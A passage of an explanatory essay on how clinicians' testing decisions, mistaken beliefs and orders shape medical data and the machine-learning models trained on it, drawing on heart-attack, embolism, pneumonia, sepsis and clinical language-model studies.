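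Doctors were therefore ordering many tests that the patient's record could have shown to be nearly pointless. Yet they tested only 38.3 percent of patients in the highest range of predicted risk. Hospitals that earn money from each test have a reason to test too much, but that does not explain why doctors would fail to test the patients most likely to need it.

### When the model and the doctor disagree

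Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not count every untested high-risk patient as a doctor's mistake, because doctors can see how a patient looks and hear what the patient says, and the model lacked most of this information. The model used some information about what later happened to untested patients, but the test results it learned from came only from patients whom doctors chose to test, who may well be sicker than other people with similar records.

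The model's predictions could be far wrong. Doctors' tests found 266 blockages among the held-out patients. Taken at face value, the predictions implied another 2,738 among high-risk patients who went untested, which the researchers considered implausible.

The researchers then directly examined one piece of private information, the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Doctors could see a patient's ECG when there was one, but the main model could not use it because fewer than a third of visits had one. In a second model that included the ECG, predicted risk was lower for 97.5 percent of the patients who had an ECG and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group.

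Doctors also used the ECG sensibly, according to the appendix to Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021). Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with ST elevation, a classic warning sign, were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be tested, and their tests were 24.7 points more likely to be positive. A nonspecific T-wave abnormality raised the chance of testing by 4.1 points but had no detectable effect on the results. This may be the closest the study comes to showing doctors acting on a worthless sign, but the evidence is weak because the results cover only tested patients and cardiologists wrote up the ECG readings afterwards.

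### What happened to the untested patients

To find out whether doctors were right not to test certain patients, the researchers checked what happened to those patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests and other dangerous heart rhythms, and new heart attack diagnoses backed by a positive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Widely used decision rules recommend considering a test when the rate of such events exceeds 2 percent.

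Among all eligible untested patients, the rate was 1.1 percent, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk group, which contained 0.15 percent of untested patients, and 6.8 percent in the next group.

If the doctors had recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG or a troponin test, since both are cheap and doctors use them on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among untested patients in the top fifth of the risk range, 4.2 percent of those with no ECG had one of these events, as did 6.3 percent of those with no troponin test. The groups are small, and only the 6.3 percent figure is clearly above 2 percent on its own, since the 4.2 percent figure has a standard error of 1.9 points.

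The last check compared patients who arrived during different triage shifts, because triage staff can influence whether a doctor considers a heart problem. Some shifts led to more testing than others, although their patients had similar recorded characteristics. Overall, arriving during a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on survival. Among patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, 7.7 percent of whom died within a year, estimated mortality was about a third lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest.

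This is the most direct evidence that doctors were missing patients they should have tested, because it doesn't depend on the model being right about any particular patient. It is also imprecise, and high-testing shifts may have given better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that generally better care should also have helped patients at low risk of a blockage, and they found no sign that those patients did better.

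### Too few variables

The researchers then looked for a pattern in doctors' errors. They trained a series of formulas to predict test results, allowing each a different number of variables. The formula that best predicted results in new patients used 224 variables, while the one that best matched doctors' decisions used 49. In a national sample of Medicare patients, the corresponding numbers were 299 and 21.

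Only the difference in complexity between the formulas is meaningful, because the method chooses somewhat arbitrarily among variables that carry similar information. The figure of 49 is therefore not a count of the facts doctors consider about each patient. The extra information in the larger formula helped predict test results but had no detectable relationship with whom doctors tested. These doctors seem to have reasoned too simply, whereas Dawes, Faust and Meehl had thought that people reason in too complicated a way and that formulas do better because they are simpler.

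Adding the variables missing from the simple formula raised the share of variation in test results that the researchers could explain only from 21.8 to 22.7 percent, so the simple formula already captured most of what was predictable. But the missing variables mattered more for the high-risk patients whom doctors didn't test, 74 percent of whom were in the fifth of patients whose risk the simple formula understated most.

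### The weight of chest pain

Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who came in with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test, a very large difference given that doctors test patients in only 2.9 percent of visits. Shortness of breath raised the likelihood of testing by 7.4 points, while back pain lowered it by 1 point.

The researchers extended this comparison to whole categories of information by also predicting risk from symptoms alone, from demographics alone, and so on. If doctors weighted everything correctly, these partial predictions should not help explain who gets tested among patients with the same full prediction. But among such patients, those whose symptom-based prediction was 10 points higher were 8.6 points more likely to be tested. Those whose prediction from past laboratory results and vital signs was 10 points higher were 2.1 points less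 likely to be tested. Predictions from past diagnoses and procedures made little difference.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors give too much weight to representative symptoms, those more common in patients with a disease than in others. They adapt a formula from research on stereotypes. If $B$ is a blockage and $M$ a symptom, the doctor's estimate of the risk is

$$P(B \mid M) \times g\!\left(\frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(M \mid \text{not } B)}\right)$$

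where $g$ is a function that rises with the ratio inside it. That ratio is a perfectly good piece of evidence. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio, and a correct estimate of $P(B \mid M)$ already takes it into account. The error in the formula is to count the same evidence again.

Chest pain was the main symptom for 64.6 percent of patients treated for a blockage (691 of 1,069) and in 6.93 percent of all visits, a ratio of 9.33. The ratio is 2.18 for shortness of breath and 0.13 for abdominal pain. The appendix divides by all visits instead of visits without a blockage, which makes little difference because blockages are rare.

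To test the idea, the researchers predicted patients' risk from only the nine symptoms with a ratio above 1. This prediction explained testing better than the prediction from all symptoms, whose coefficient fell from 0.89 to 0.27 when both were included in the same model. Patients with the highest nine-symptom risk were 16.2 percentage points more likely to get a test than their all-symptom risk warranted, about the same increase as going from the 50th to the 98th percentile of all-symptom risk.

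Three of the nine "symptoms" are questionable examples of a stereotype: cardiac arrest, referral for an ECG and referral for a suspected heart attack. A doctor who tests a patient referred for a suspected heart attack is using the referring physician's information. The three together account for only about 0.15 percent of visits, so they probably matter less than chest pain, but they make the evidence for the psychological explanation less clear.

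A more basic problem is that these results could arise without a false belief. A doctor might know exactly how often patients with chest pain have a blockage but never look at their laboratory results. Among patients with the same overall risk, this doctor would test those with chest pain more often, because the doctor wouldn't know what had raised the others' risk. The doctor would seem to overweight chest pain despite having a correct belief about it. Part of the apparent excess may therefore come from neglecting other signs, though the data don't show how much.

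### What the doctors got right

For each of the 49 variables in the simple formula, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared its correlation with a positive result to its correlation with the decision to test. The two correlations rose together, with an $R^2$ of 0.433, and the researchers conclude that doctors mostly weight the variables they use correctly. "Mostly" slightly overstates the result, since more than half of the variation is unexplained. But the held-out data contained only about 1,800 tests, and chance variation in their results would keep the $R^2$ below 1 even if doctors weighted every variable perfectly.

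Doctors' testing decisions also seem to improve with experience. By the study's estimates, a doctor with ten more years of practice is about 4 percentage points more likely to test a patient with a predicted risk of 40 percent, and slightly less likely to test one with a risk of 1 percent. This is more encouraging than Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that experts weight cues no better than novices. But the link with experience is only a correlation, and doctors with long careers may differ from recent graduates in other ways.

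Doctors' private information also complicates the chest pain result. Suppose 8 percent of 1,000 patients with chest pain and 2 percent of 1,000 patients with dizziness have a blockage. A doctor tests 400 of the first group and finds 60 blockages. From the second group, the doctor tests only the 40 with alarming ECGs and finds 6. In both groups, 15 percent of tests are positive, so a model trained on those tests without the ECGs would estimate everyone's risk at 15 percent. The doctor would then seem to test patients with chest pain ten times as often as equally risky patients with dizziness, when the true risk is four times as high for chest pain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their findings on individual biases suggestive, partly because hidden information can distort them.

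Chest pain is still a useful sign of a blockage. About 4 percent of visits for chest pain ended in treatment for one, compared with 0.4 percent of all visits. Doctors test patients with chest pain more, which exaggerates the difference, but they would have to miss an enormous number of blockages in other patients for it to disappear. If the researchers are right that doctors give chest pain too much weight, it fits the part of Chapman's definition covering real associations that are weaker than people report. By contrast, doctors neglect past laboratory results and vital signs, which are also valid signs.

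### Blood clots in the lung

A study of pulmonary embolism found some similar errors. A pulmonary embolism is a blockage of an artery in the lung, usually by a blood clot, and doctors diagnose it with a CT scan. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examined 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. Doctors ordered a scan at 3.8 percent of the visits, and 6.9 percent of the scans were positive, meaning the hospital admitted the patient with a diagnosis of embolism.

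The table gives their figures for three items in a patient's history. The last column is the product of the first two. COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition that causes breathlessness.

| History | Scanned | Positive among those scanned | Positives per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD | 4.7% | 5.2% | 2.4 |
| No COPD | 3.6% | 7.4% | 2.7 |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
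| No prostate cancer | 3.8% | 6.8% | 2.6 |
| In hospital within past 30 days | 4.7% | 19.8% | 9.2 |
| Not in hospital within past 30 days | 3.8% | 6.6% | 2.5 |

Doctors scanned patients with COPD about 30 percent more often than other patients but found slightly fewer embolisms per visit. COPD therefore seems worthless, or even slightly misleading, as a reason to suspect an embolism in these patients, although the comparison does not adjust for age or other illnesses. A lower share of positive scans would not by itself show that doctors overweight COPD, because scanning more people in any group usually brings in lower-risk patients.

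Abaluck and colleagues made such adjustments with a statistical model in which each doctor orders a scan when the patient's apparent risk exceeds that doctor's threshold. If doctors weight two conditions correctly, and both raise testing equally, both should also raise the rate of positive scans equally. By this standard, doctors underestimated the risk after a recent hospital stay by 10.7 percentage points and the risk from metastatic cancer by 7.3. They overestimated the risk from COPD by 1.8 points and from ischemic heart disease by 2.3. The average doctor's threshold was 5.6 percent, so errors of this size could easily change whether a doctor orders a scan.

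The overweighted conditions tend to cause chest pain or breathlessness, which are also symptoms of an embolism. Similarly, in the heart attack findings, doctors responded strongly to how the patient presented and too little to the patient's history. In a simulation with corrected weights, doctors ordered 12 percent more scans and found 37 percent more positives.

Some testing decisions may reflect missing information rather than mistaken beliefs. For example, an emergency doctor may never have learned that the patient was in hospital three weeks earlier. Doctors might also use a lower threshold for testing some kinds of patients, and Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this from a belief that those patients are at higher risk. However, they found no obvious reason why detecting an embolism would be more valuable in patients with most of the overweighted conditions.

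The scans are also imperfect, and at the error rates Abaluck and colleagues prefer, more than half of the positive results would be false. Random false positives could not have created the differences between groups, but it would be a bigger problem if radiologists read an ambiguous scan differently because they knew the patient had cancer.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's main criticism concerns private information. Abaluck and colleagues allowed for it but assumed that it is distributed the same way across patients and doctors. Their results changed little when they relaxed this assumption for doctors. However, they did not follow untested patients to see who became ill, so their evidence that doctors missed high-risk patients depends more on their statistical model than the heart attack evidence does.

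### Mistaken weights or limited skill

Some apparent mistaken beliefs may come from difficulty reading the evidence. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses in more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. In an early version of the study, differences in skill explained 44 percent of the variation in radiologists' decisions. Less skilled radiologists also diagnosed pneumonia on weaker evidence, which made sense because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm.

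The radiologists in this account know that their perception is unreliable and allow for it, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that doctors are unaware of their errors. Doctors' awareness of their limits could explain much overtesting, but it less naturally explains why some high-risk patients never got an ECG.

In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2016) separated doctors' skill at performing procedures from their skill at deciding who needs one. They found that better decisions would mean fewer cesarean sections for low-risk births and more for high-risk ones. Like the heart attack study, this suggests that simply telling doctors to do less would not fix the problem. In the heart attack study, doctors on low-testing triage shifts cut testing of the highest-risk patients by about the same proportion as testing of the lowest-risk ones.

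### What a model would learn from these decisions

None of these studies trained a model to copy doctors' test orders and then checked it against patients' outcomes, so we can only infer what such a model would learn. The heart attack records suggest that a model trained on doctors' orders instead of test results would, with enough data, learn to recommend testing more often for patients with chest pain than for patients at the same risk without it. If doctors tested 5 percent of patients without chest pain at a given level of risk, they would test about 21 percent of those with it. That 16-point difference is already an average across the hospital's doctors, so pooling their records would not remove it.

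The model would also learn to make little use of past laboratory results and vital signs, since doctors' orders hardly reflect them. In the embolism data, it would learn to recommend more scans for patients with COPD. It would learn this whether doctors held a false belief, lacked the patient's history or were afraid of missing something, because the order looks the same in the record. Reproducing these patterns would also raise the model's score when it was tested against held-out orders.

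Such a model would still be far better than the one trained on fingernail flecks. Doctors tested 1.2 percent of patients in the lowest range of predicted risk and 38.3 percent in the highest, so their orders reflect a lot of valid knowledge. Obermeyer, in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, warns that automating human judgment "replicates all the problems in human judgment". That is slightly too pessimistic, since a model would average out much of the inconsistency between orders. The warning also leaves out that the model could lose some of what doctors do well. If a doctor rightly skips a test after seeing a normal ECG, a model without access to ECGs learns only that patients with similar records are seldom tested. It would then give the same low score to the next such patient, even if that patient's ECG were alarming.

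## Outcome labels that clinicians' decisions have shaped

A developer who does not want a model to copy doctors' test orders can train it on patients' outcomes instead, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with the results of heart attack tests. But clinicians' beliefs can still influence the model. Clinicians decide whom to test, so some outcomes are never recorded, and their treatments change other outcomes. The model's inputs also include clinicians' orders, which may predict the outcome better than the patient's blood results do.

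### Patients nobody tested

A model trained only on patients who took the relevant test might work only for the small fraction of people whom doctors test, so many developers count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) cites models that predict sepsis and infections caught in hospital as common examples.

Suppose 10 percent of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors wrongly believe that it is rarer in group B. They test fewer people in that group, and only those who seem most ill. The test is always right.

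| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 400 | 100 |
| Positive tests | 80 | 40 |
| Apparent rate if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 4% |
| Apparent rate among tested patients only | 20% | 40% |

A model that counts untested patients as healthy wrongly learns that group B has half the risk of group A, much as the doctors believed, while a model trained only on tested patients wrongly learns that group B has twice the risk. These errors occur even though every test result in the records is correct.

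Ordinary evaluation would again miss the problem because it uses the recorded labels, against which the first model's AUROC is 0.59. Its AUROC against the disease itself is 0.50. If the hospital then tested only patients with a predicted risk above 5 percent, it would stop testing group B, and the next year's records would show no disease in that group. Chang and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop.

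Removing group membership from the model's inputs would only partly help. If nothing else in the record distinguished the two groups, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 6 percent, which is equal but too low. Chang and colleagues proved that unequal testing does not make a model rank patients better in one group than in the other if the groups have the same features and the same relationship between features and disease. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice, since features such as blood pressure often differ between groups.

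Their other theorems concern groups that do differ, and here the effect on a model depends heavily on why doctors miss cases. If doctors weight the signs correctly but require too high a risk before ordering a test, they miss the cases at lowest risk. Under the theorems' assumptions, a model trained on the results can still rank patients within each group correctly. If doctors rely on a worthless sign, they also miss patients at high risk, and the model can rank patients incorrectly. An invalid association therefore harms the model's ranking more than general reluctance to test does.

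Chang and colleagues checked the theory on simulated patients with ten features each, training one model on the true conditions and another on the test results. When they undertested the group with less disease, the difference in AUROC between the groups never exceeded 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's cases went undetected, because most of the disease was in the other group and few labels were wrong overall. When they undertested the group with more disease, the difference grew as doctors missed more cases. The difference also grew when different features indicated the disease in each group, as may happen with heart attacks in women and men.

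In the simulations, a patient's features completely determined whether the patient was ill, which is never true of medical records. The researchers also compared real testing rates across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This does not prove that doctors undertested them, because the two groups may have come to the hospital with different illnesses. The evidence that undertesting harms models comes from the simulations.

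### Scores based on incomplete labels

Missing labels can also make a model look worse or better than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that estimated every patient's risk exactly. Its AUROC was 0.84 rather than 1 because the outcomes were partly random. The same model scored 0.68 when they kept labels mainly for patients whose risk was near 50 percent, and 0.91 when they kept labels mainly for patients whose risk was clearly high or low.

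In those two simulations, whether a patient's label was missing depended only on features in the record, and the model's risk estimates still looked accurate. When the outcome itself affected which labels were missing, and half of the sick patients had none, the AUROC stayed at 0.84 but the model seemed to overestimate risk. Developers therefore need to know why labels are missing before they can tell which measurements to trust.

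Corbin and colleagues also trained models on Stanford records to predict whether three common blood tests would be abnormal. They simulated an alert that advised doctors to skip a test when the model was confident of the result. The remaining results came mostly from hard cases, so the models' apparent AUROC fell by up to 20 percent although the models had not changed. The researchers could recover the true figure by withholding some alerts at random. Doctors may cause a similar distortion without any alert, since they often skip tests when the answer seems obvious.

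Patients with plenty of data are also unrepresentative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. A developer who keeps only patients with complete records will therefore tend to select sick people.

### When treatment works

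Whether a patient dies depends partly on treatment. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used eight methods to build models from data on 9,847 patients and tested the models on another 4,352.

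*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

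Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for patients with pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 20 percent of patients with asthma would die if treated at home, compared with 10 percent of others, and that intensive care lowers the rate for patients with asthma to 5 percent. In the records, patients with asthma would then die half as often as other patients. A model trained on these records could predict deaths accurately, but if a hospital relied on it to send patients with asthma home, their death rate would quadruple to 20 percent.

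The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they could not see.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, and it too associated asthma with lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal such errors, because they received the same care. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the uncorrected model would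 suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under usual care, while a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know how they would fare without that care.

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but it seems to have come from doctors' reasoning about the pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS abstract of a talk about the project, reports that the doctors think most of these patients were "probably" admitted at once. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. To the extent that this is right, the pattern reflects patients' behavior as well as doctors' beliefs.

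In the asthma case, doctors had a valid belief and acted on it well, which made a dangerous condition look safe. A false belief can also distort outcomes. Suppose 10 percent of patients die whether or not they have a certain sign, but doctors think the sign is ominous and give extra treatment to patients who have it. If the treatment halves their death rate, the worthless sign will look protective in the records. If the treatment instead raises their death rate to 15 percent, the sign will look dangerous, which would seem to confirm the doctors' belief. In either case, a model trained on these deaths would learn a false association even though every death was recorded correctly.

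### What an order reveals

Treatments can also mislead as inputs. *Using Highly Detailed Administrative Data to Predict Pneumonia Mortality* describes a model built from the billing data of 200,870 patients, with an AUROC of 0.85. Treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, was among the strongest predictors of death. Doctors give these drugs to people who are already gravely ill. Records of their use therefore help in comparing how sick different hospitals' patients are, but a doctor who has just ordered a vasopressor already knows, without a model, that the patient is in danger.

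Vasopressor use is a care-process signal, which is information in the record about what clinicians did rather than about the patient's physiology. Even the time of a routine blood test can be such a signal. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared predictions of three-year survival based on the test's result with predictions based on when it was ordered.

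Survival can vary with the time of day at which patients have a white blood cell count, a common test for infection and other illnesses. Among patients with a normal result at 4 a.m., 85.4 percent survived, compared with 93.0 percent of those with an abnormally low result at 4 p.m. and 91.4 percent of those with an abnormally high result at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Patients tested at night are also more often staying in the hospital, which explains part of the difference but not all of it.

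For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test usually did worse, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol and other tests common at routine checkups, they did better. For 118 of 174 tests, Agniel and colleagues report that timing predicted survival better than the result did. This comparison used pairs of consecutive tests and counted the interval between them as part of the timing. When they used only one test per patient, timing and results were about equally useful. The result was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day of the test was the best for 118.

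The models were deliberately simple, and a fuller record would contain many other clues to a patient's health. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so timing may carry biological information. Researchers can also mistake a testing pattern for biology. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar to biology, but later work found that it came at least partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

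### Predicting from doctors' actions alone

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked how well a model could perform with almost no information about a patient's physiology. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals. The records listed what staff had done on the first day, such as ordering a test, giving a drug or assigning a monitored bed, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers compared their models with published ones that used full medical records.

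| AUROC for predicting | Billing records of the first day | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| A long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The models without physiology achieved between 78 and 89 percent of the full models' advantage over guessing. The comparison is rough, because the full models came from two hospitals and had 24 hours of data, while a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of data to the billing model. The comparison also doesn't prove that the full models rely on doctors' actions. Orders and blood results carry much of the same information, so a model could reach similar accuracy with either. But it shows that a high AUROC is poor evidence that a model has learned something about patients that their doctors don't know.

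Through these signals, a doctor's false belief can affect a model even when every label is correct. Suppose doctors order a test for 200 patients, 100 because of a valid sign and 100 because of a worthless one. The disease is present in 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. A model whose only input is the test order will estimate everyone's risk at 20 percent, twice the true figure for the second group. Training on outcomes can correct this error if the record also includes which sign each patient had, but records often omit the reason for the test.

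### Sepsis alerts before and after doctors act

Researchers can use the timing of sepsis alerts to measure how much a working system depends on doctors' suspicions. Epic's sepsis model, which many American hospitals have used, calculates a risk score every 20 minutes during a patient's stay. An alert is most useful before anyone has recognized the sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis.

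They scored the model in three ways. One used its predictions from the entire stay, and another used only those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third, and strictest, also excluded every prediction made after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Predictions used | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
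|---|---|---|---|
| Entire stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the sepsis model's predictions were no better than guessing. Evaluations usually count only predictions made before the patient meets the sepsis criteria, but clinicians had already acted by then in 84.8 percent of the sepsis cases, so the model still gets credit for repeating what they suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the same problem as one of timing, because the data that make the model more accurate may arrive too late to help.

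A patient may meet the criteria for a label only after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before sepsis began according to the Sepsis-3 definition. A model trained to predict the Sepsis-3 onset time can use hours of data that already reflect clinicians' decisions.

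Not all of the drop in Epic's AUROC shows dependence on doctors, because predicting earlier is harder for any model when less has happened to the patient. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before clinicians acted. Epic's fell by 0.15, so the difference of 0.06 is a better rough estimate of the effect of using clinicians' actions.

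The study covered one medical center, and Epic disputes the conclusion. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

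These figures describe the sepsis model as hospitals used it between 2018 and 2022, and later versions may perform differently. But newer models of other kinds also receive care-process signals. For example, the data for Epic's Curiosity model (2026) include specimen markers, and NYU's Lang1 (2025) uses admission notes.

Some developers now try to measure the effect. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a recent model that uses 39 laboratory measurements. Its developers acknowledge that doctors often order these tests because they suspect a problem. They fill in missing values before making predictions, but note that the model can still partly infer which tests a patient had. They therefore run separate analyses to measure how much this information contributes. This is better practice than reporting a single AUROC without examining what contributes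 to it.

### When the suspicion is right

A model may be right to use doctors' suspicions, since they may reflect something missing from the rest of the record, such as a patient's gray color or confusion. Agniel and colleagues argue that an order at 4 a.m. reflects the physician's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, and that researchers lose valuable information if they treat it as noise. In lens model terms, the order gives the formula access to some of the unrecorded observations. Removing care-process signals could therefore make a model less accurate.

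For some purposes, it doesn't matter where a model's accuracy comes from. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models based on doctors' actions could help hospitals plan staffing or estimate how ill their patients are overall. They also propose comparing such a model with one trained directly on physiology, like a program that reads lung scans. If the first model indicates that a patient is safe but the scan model finds a probable clot, someone should look at the case again.

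The case is much weaker for an alert meant to help the same doctors whose suspicions it uses. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50, and a model simply gives a high score to everyone with an order:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{40}{50} + \tfrac{890}{950}\right) \approx 0.87$$

This happens to match the Epic model's AUROC for the entire stay, although the model here has learned only which patients worried the doctors. Among the 900 patients without an order, it cannot distinguish the ten with sepsis from the rest. For the 60 patients whom doctors wrongly suspected of having sepsis, it raises an alert that a doctor could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

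A real model would also use vital signs and blood results, so it might identify some of the ten missed patients. But it could still rely too heavily on the order. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects an illness, orders a test, gets a normal result and rules the illness out. In their example, the model still predicts high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why the predicted risk is high, those orders could raise it again.

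## Language models and the wording of clinical notes

Clinicians reveal more of their opinions in notes than in orders. Some language models, such as NYU's Lang1, were trained on notes from a hospital. General models such as GPT-4o learned mostly from other text, including websites, books and journal articles, and process a patient's notes only when someone includes them with a question. A biased diagnosis from a general model therefore does not show that the model learned the bias from medical records.

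Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, warn that clinical language models are "at risk of inheriting – and even amplifying" clinicians' biases. Few studies establish both that a model's association is wrong about patients and that it came from clinicians' records rather than from a textbook or the wording of the test. Both are needed to show that a model has inherited a bias from clinicians.

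### Before and after training on notes

Testing a model before and after it trains on clinical notes is a good way to find out what it learns from them. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers. Models of this generation fill in missing words instead of writing answers. The researchers trained SciBERT further on the roughly 2 million notes in MIMIC-III, then gave both versions sentences such as "this is a 82 yo [blank] with a discharge diagnosis of htn", where "htn" means hypertension. They scored how strongly each version favored male or female words for the blank, adjusting for how readily it used those words in general.

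The male and female scores differed significantly for two of eight medical topics before the extra training and for seven afterwards. For hypertension, the male score went from 0.41 to 0.44, while the female score went from 0.44 to −0.40. Zhang and colleagues point out that hypertension is about equally common in both sexes, so the model seems to have learned a false association from the notes.

The model's association of hypertension with men probably did not come from physicians' beliefs about the condition. Men made up 55.8 percent of the patients whose discharge notes mentioned hypertension, but they also made up about 56 percent of all patients in the study's largest set of prediction tasks, so the notes mentioned it about equally often for men and women. More likely, the model learned that most patients in this hospital were men, and the adjusted score did not fully remove this general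 preference. The results for mental illness also suggest this, because the model favored male words for mental illness after training on the notes, even though women were a slight majority of those patients.

In another example from the same paper, the researchers gave the original SciBERT model a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and asked it to complete the words "sent to". It chose "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black one. This model had trained on scientific papers, not on the hospital's notes, so its choices are not evidence of clinicians' prejudice.

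*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) looked more directly at whether such associations are valid. It examined how two models, ClinicalBERT and BioWordVec, linked gender to mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. For some diseases, the models' associations conflicted with the medical literature. This conflict is evidence that the associations were wrong, but it doesn't establish that clinicians held them.

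More recent work suggests that a model can exaggerate patterns in the notes it was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested how descriptions of a patient's demographic group changed the words that ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model trained on MIMIC-III, predicted would follow. It attributes the bias mainly to "model-internal amplification" rather than to inheritance from the notes. Both explanations can be partly true, since a model needs an initial difference to amplify. For example, if clinicians described 5 percent of one group and 4 percent of another as "difficult" in the notes, and the model predicted 8 and 3 percent, the notes would account for the direction of the predicted difference but only 1 of its 5 percentage points.

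### Changing a patient's description

Researchers can also test a model by changing only one detail in a note. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) did this with three models that predicted death in hospital and diagnoses at discharge from admission notes in MIMIC-III. The models had the same basic design and fine-tuning data but were pretrained on different text. The researchers altered the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 test notes and compared the predictions.

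The models had similar AUROCs for diagnosis, between 0.83 and 0.84, but the changes to the notes affected their predictions quite differently. When a note described the patient as African American, PubMedBERT gave higher probabilities for hypertension and drug abuse, while the other two models gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses. All three had been trained for the task on the same notes, so the differences must come at least partly from their pretraining data.

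Some of the associations were valid. One model gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which are in fact less common in men. Hypertension really is more common among Black Americans. The association with drug abuse is harder to judge, because the label is a recorded diagnosis and may partly reflect which patients doctors suspected of using drugs.

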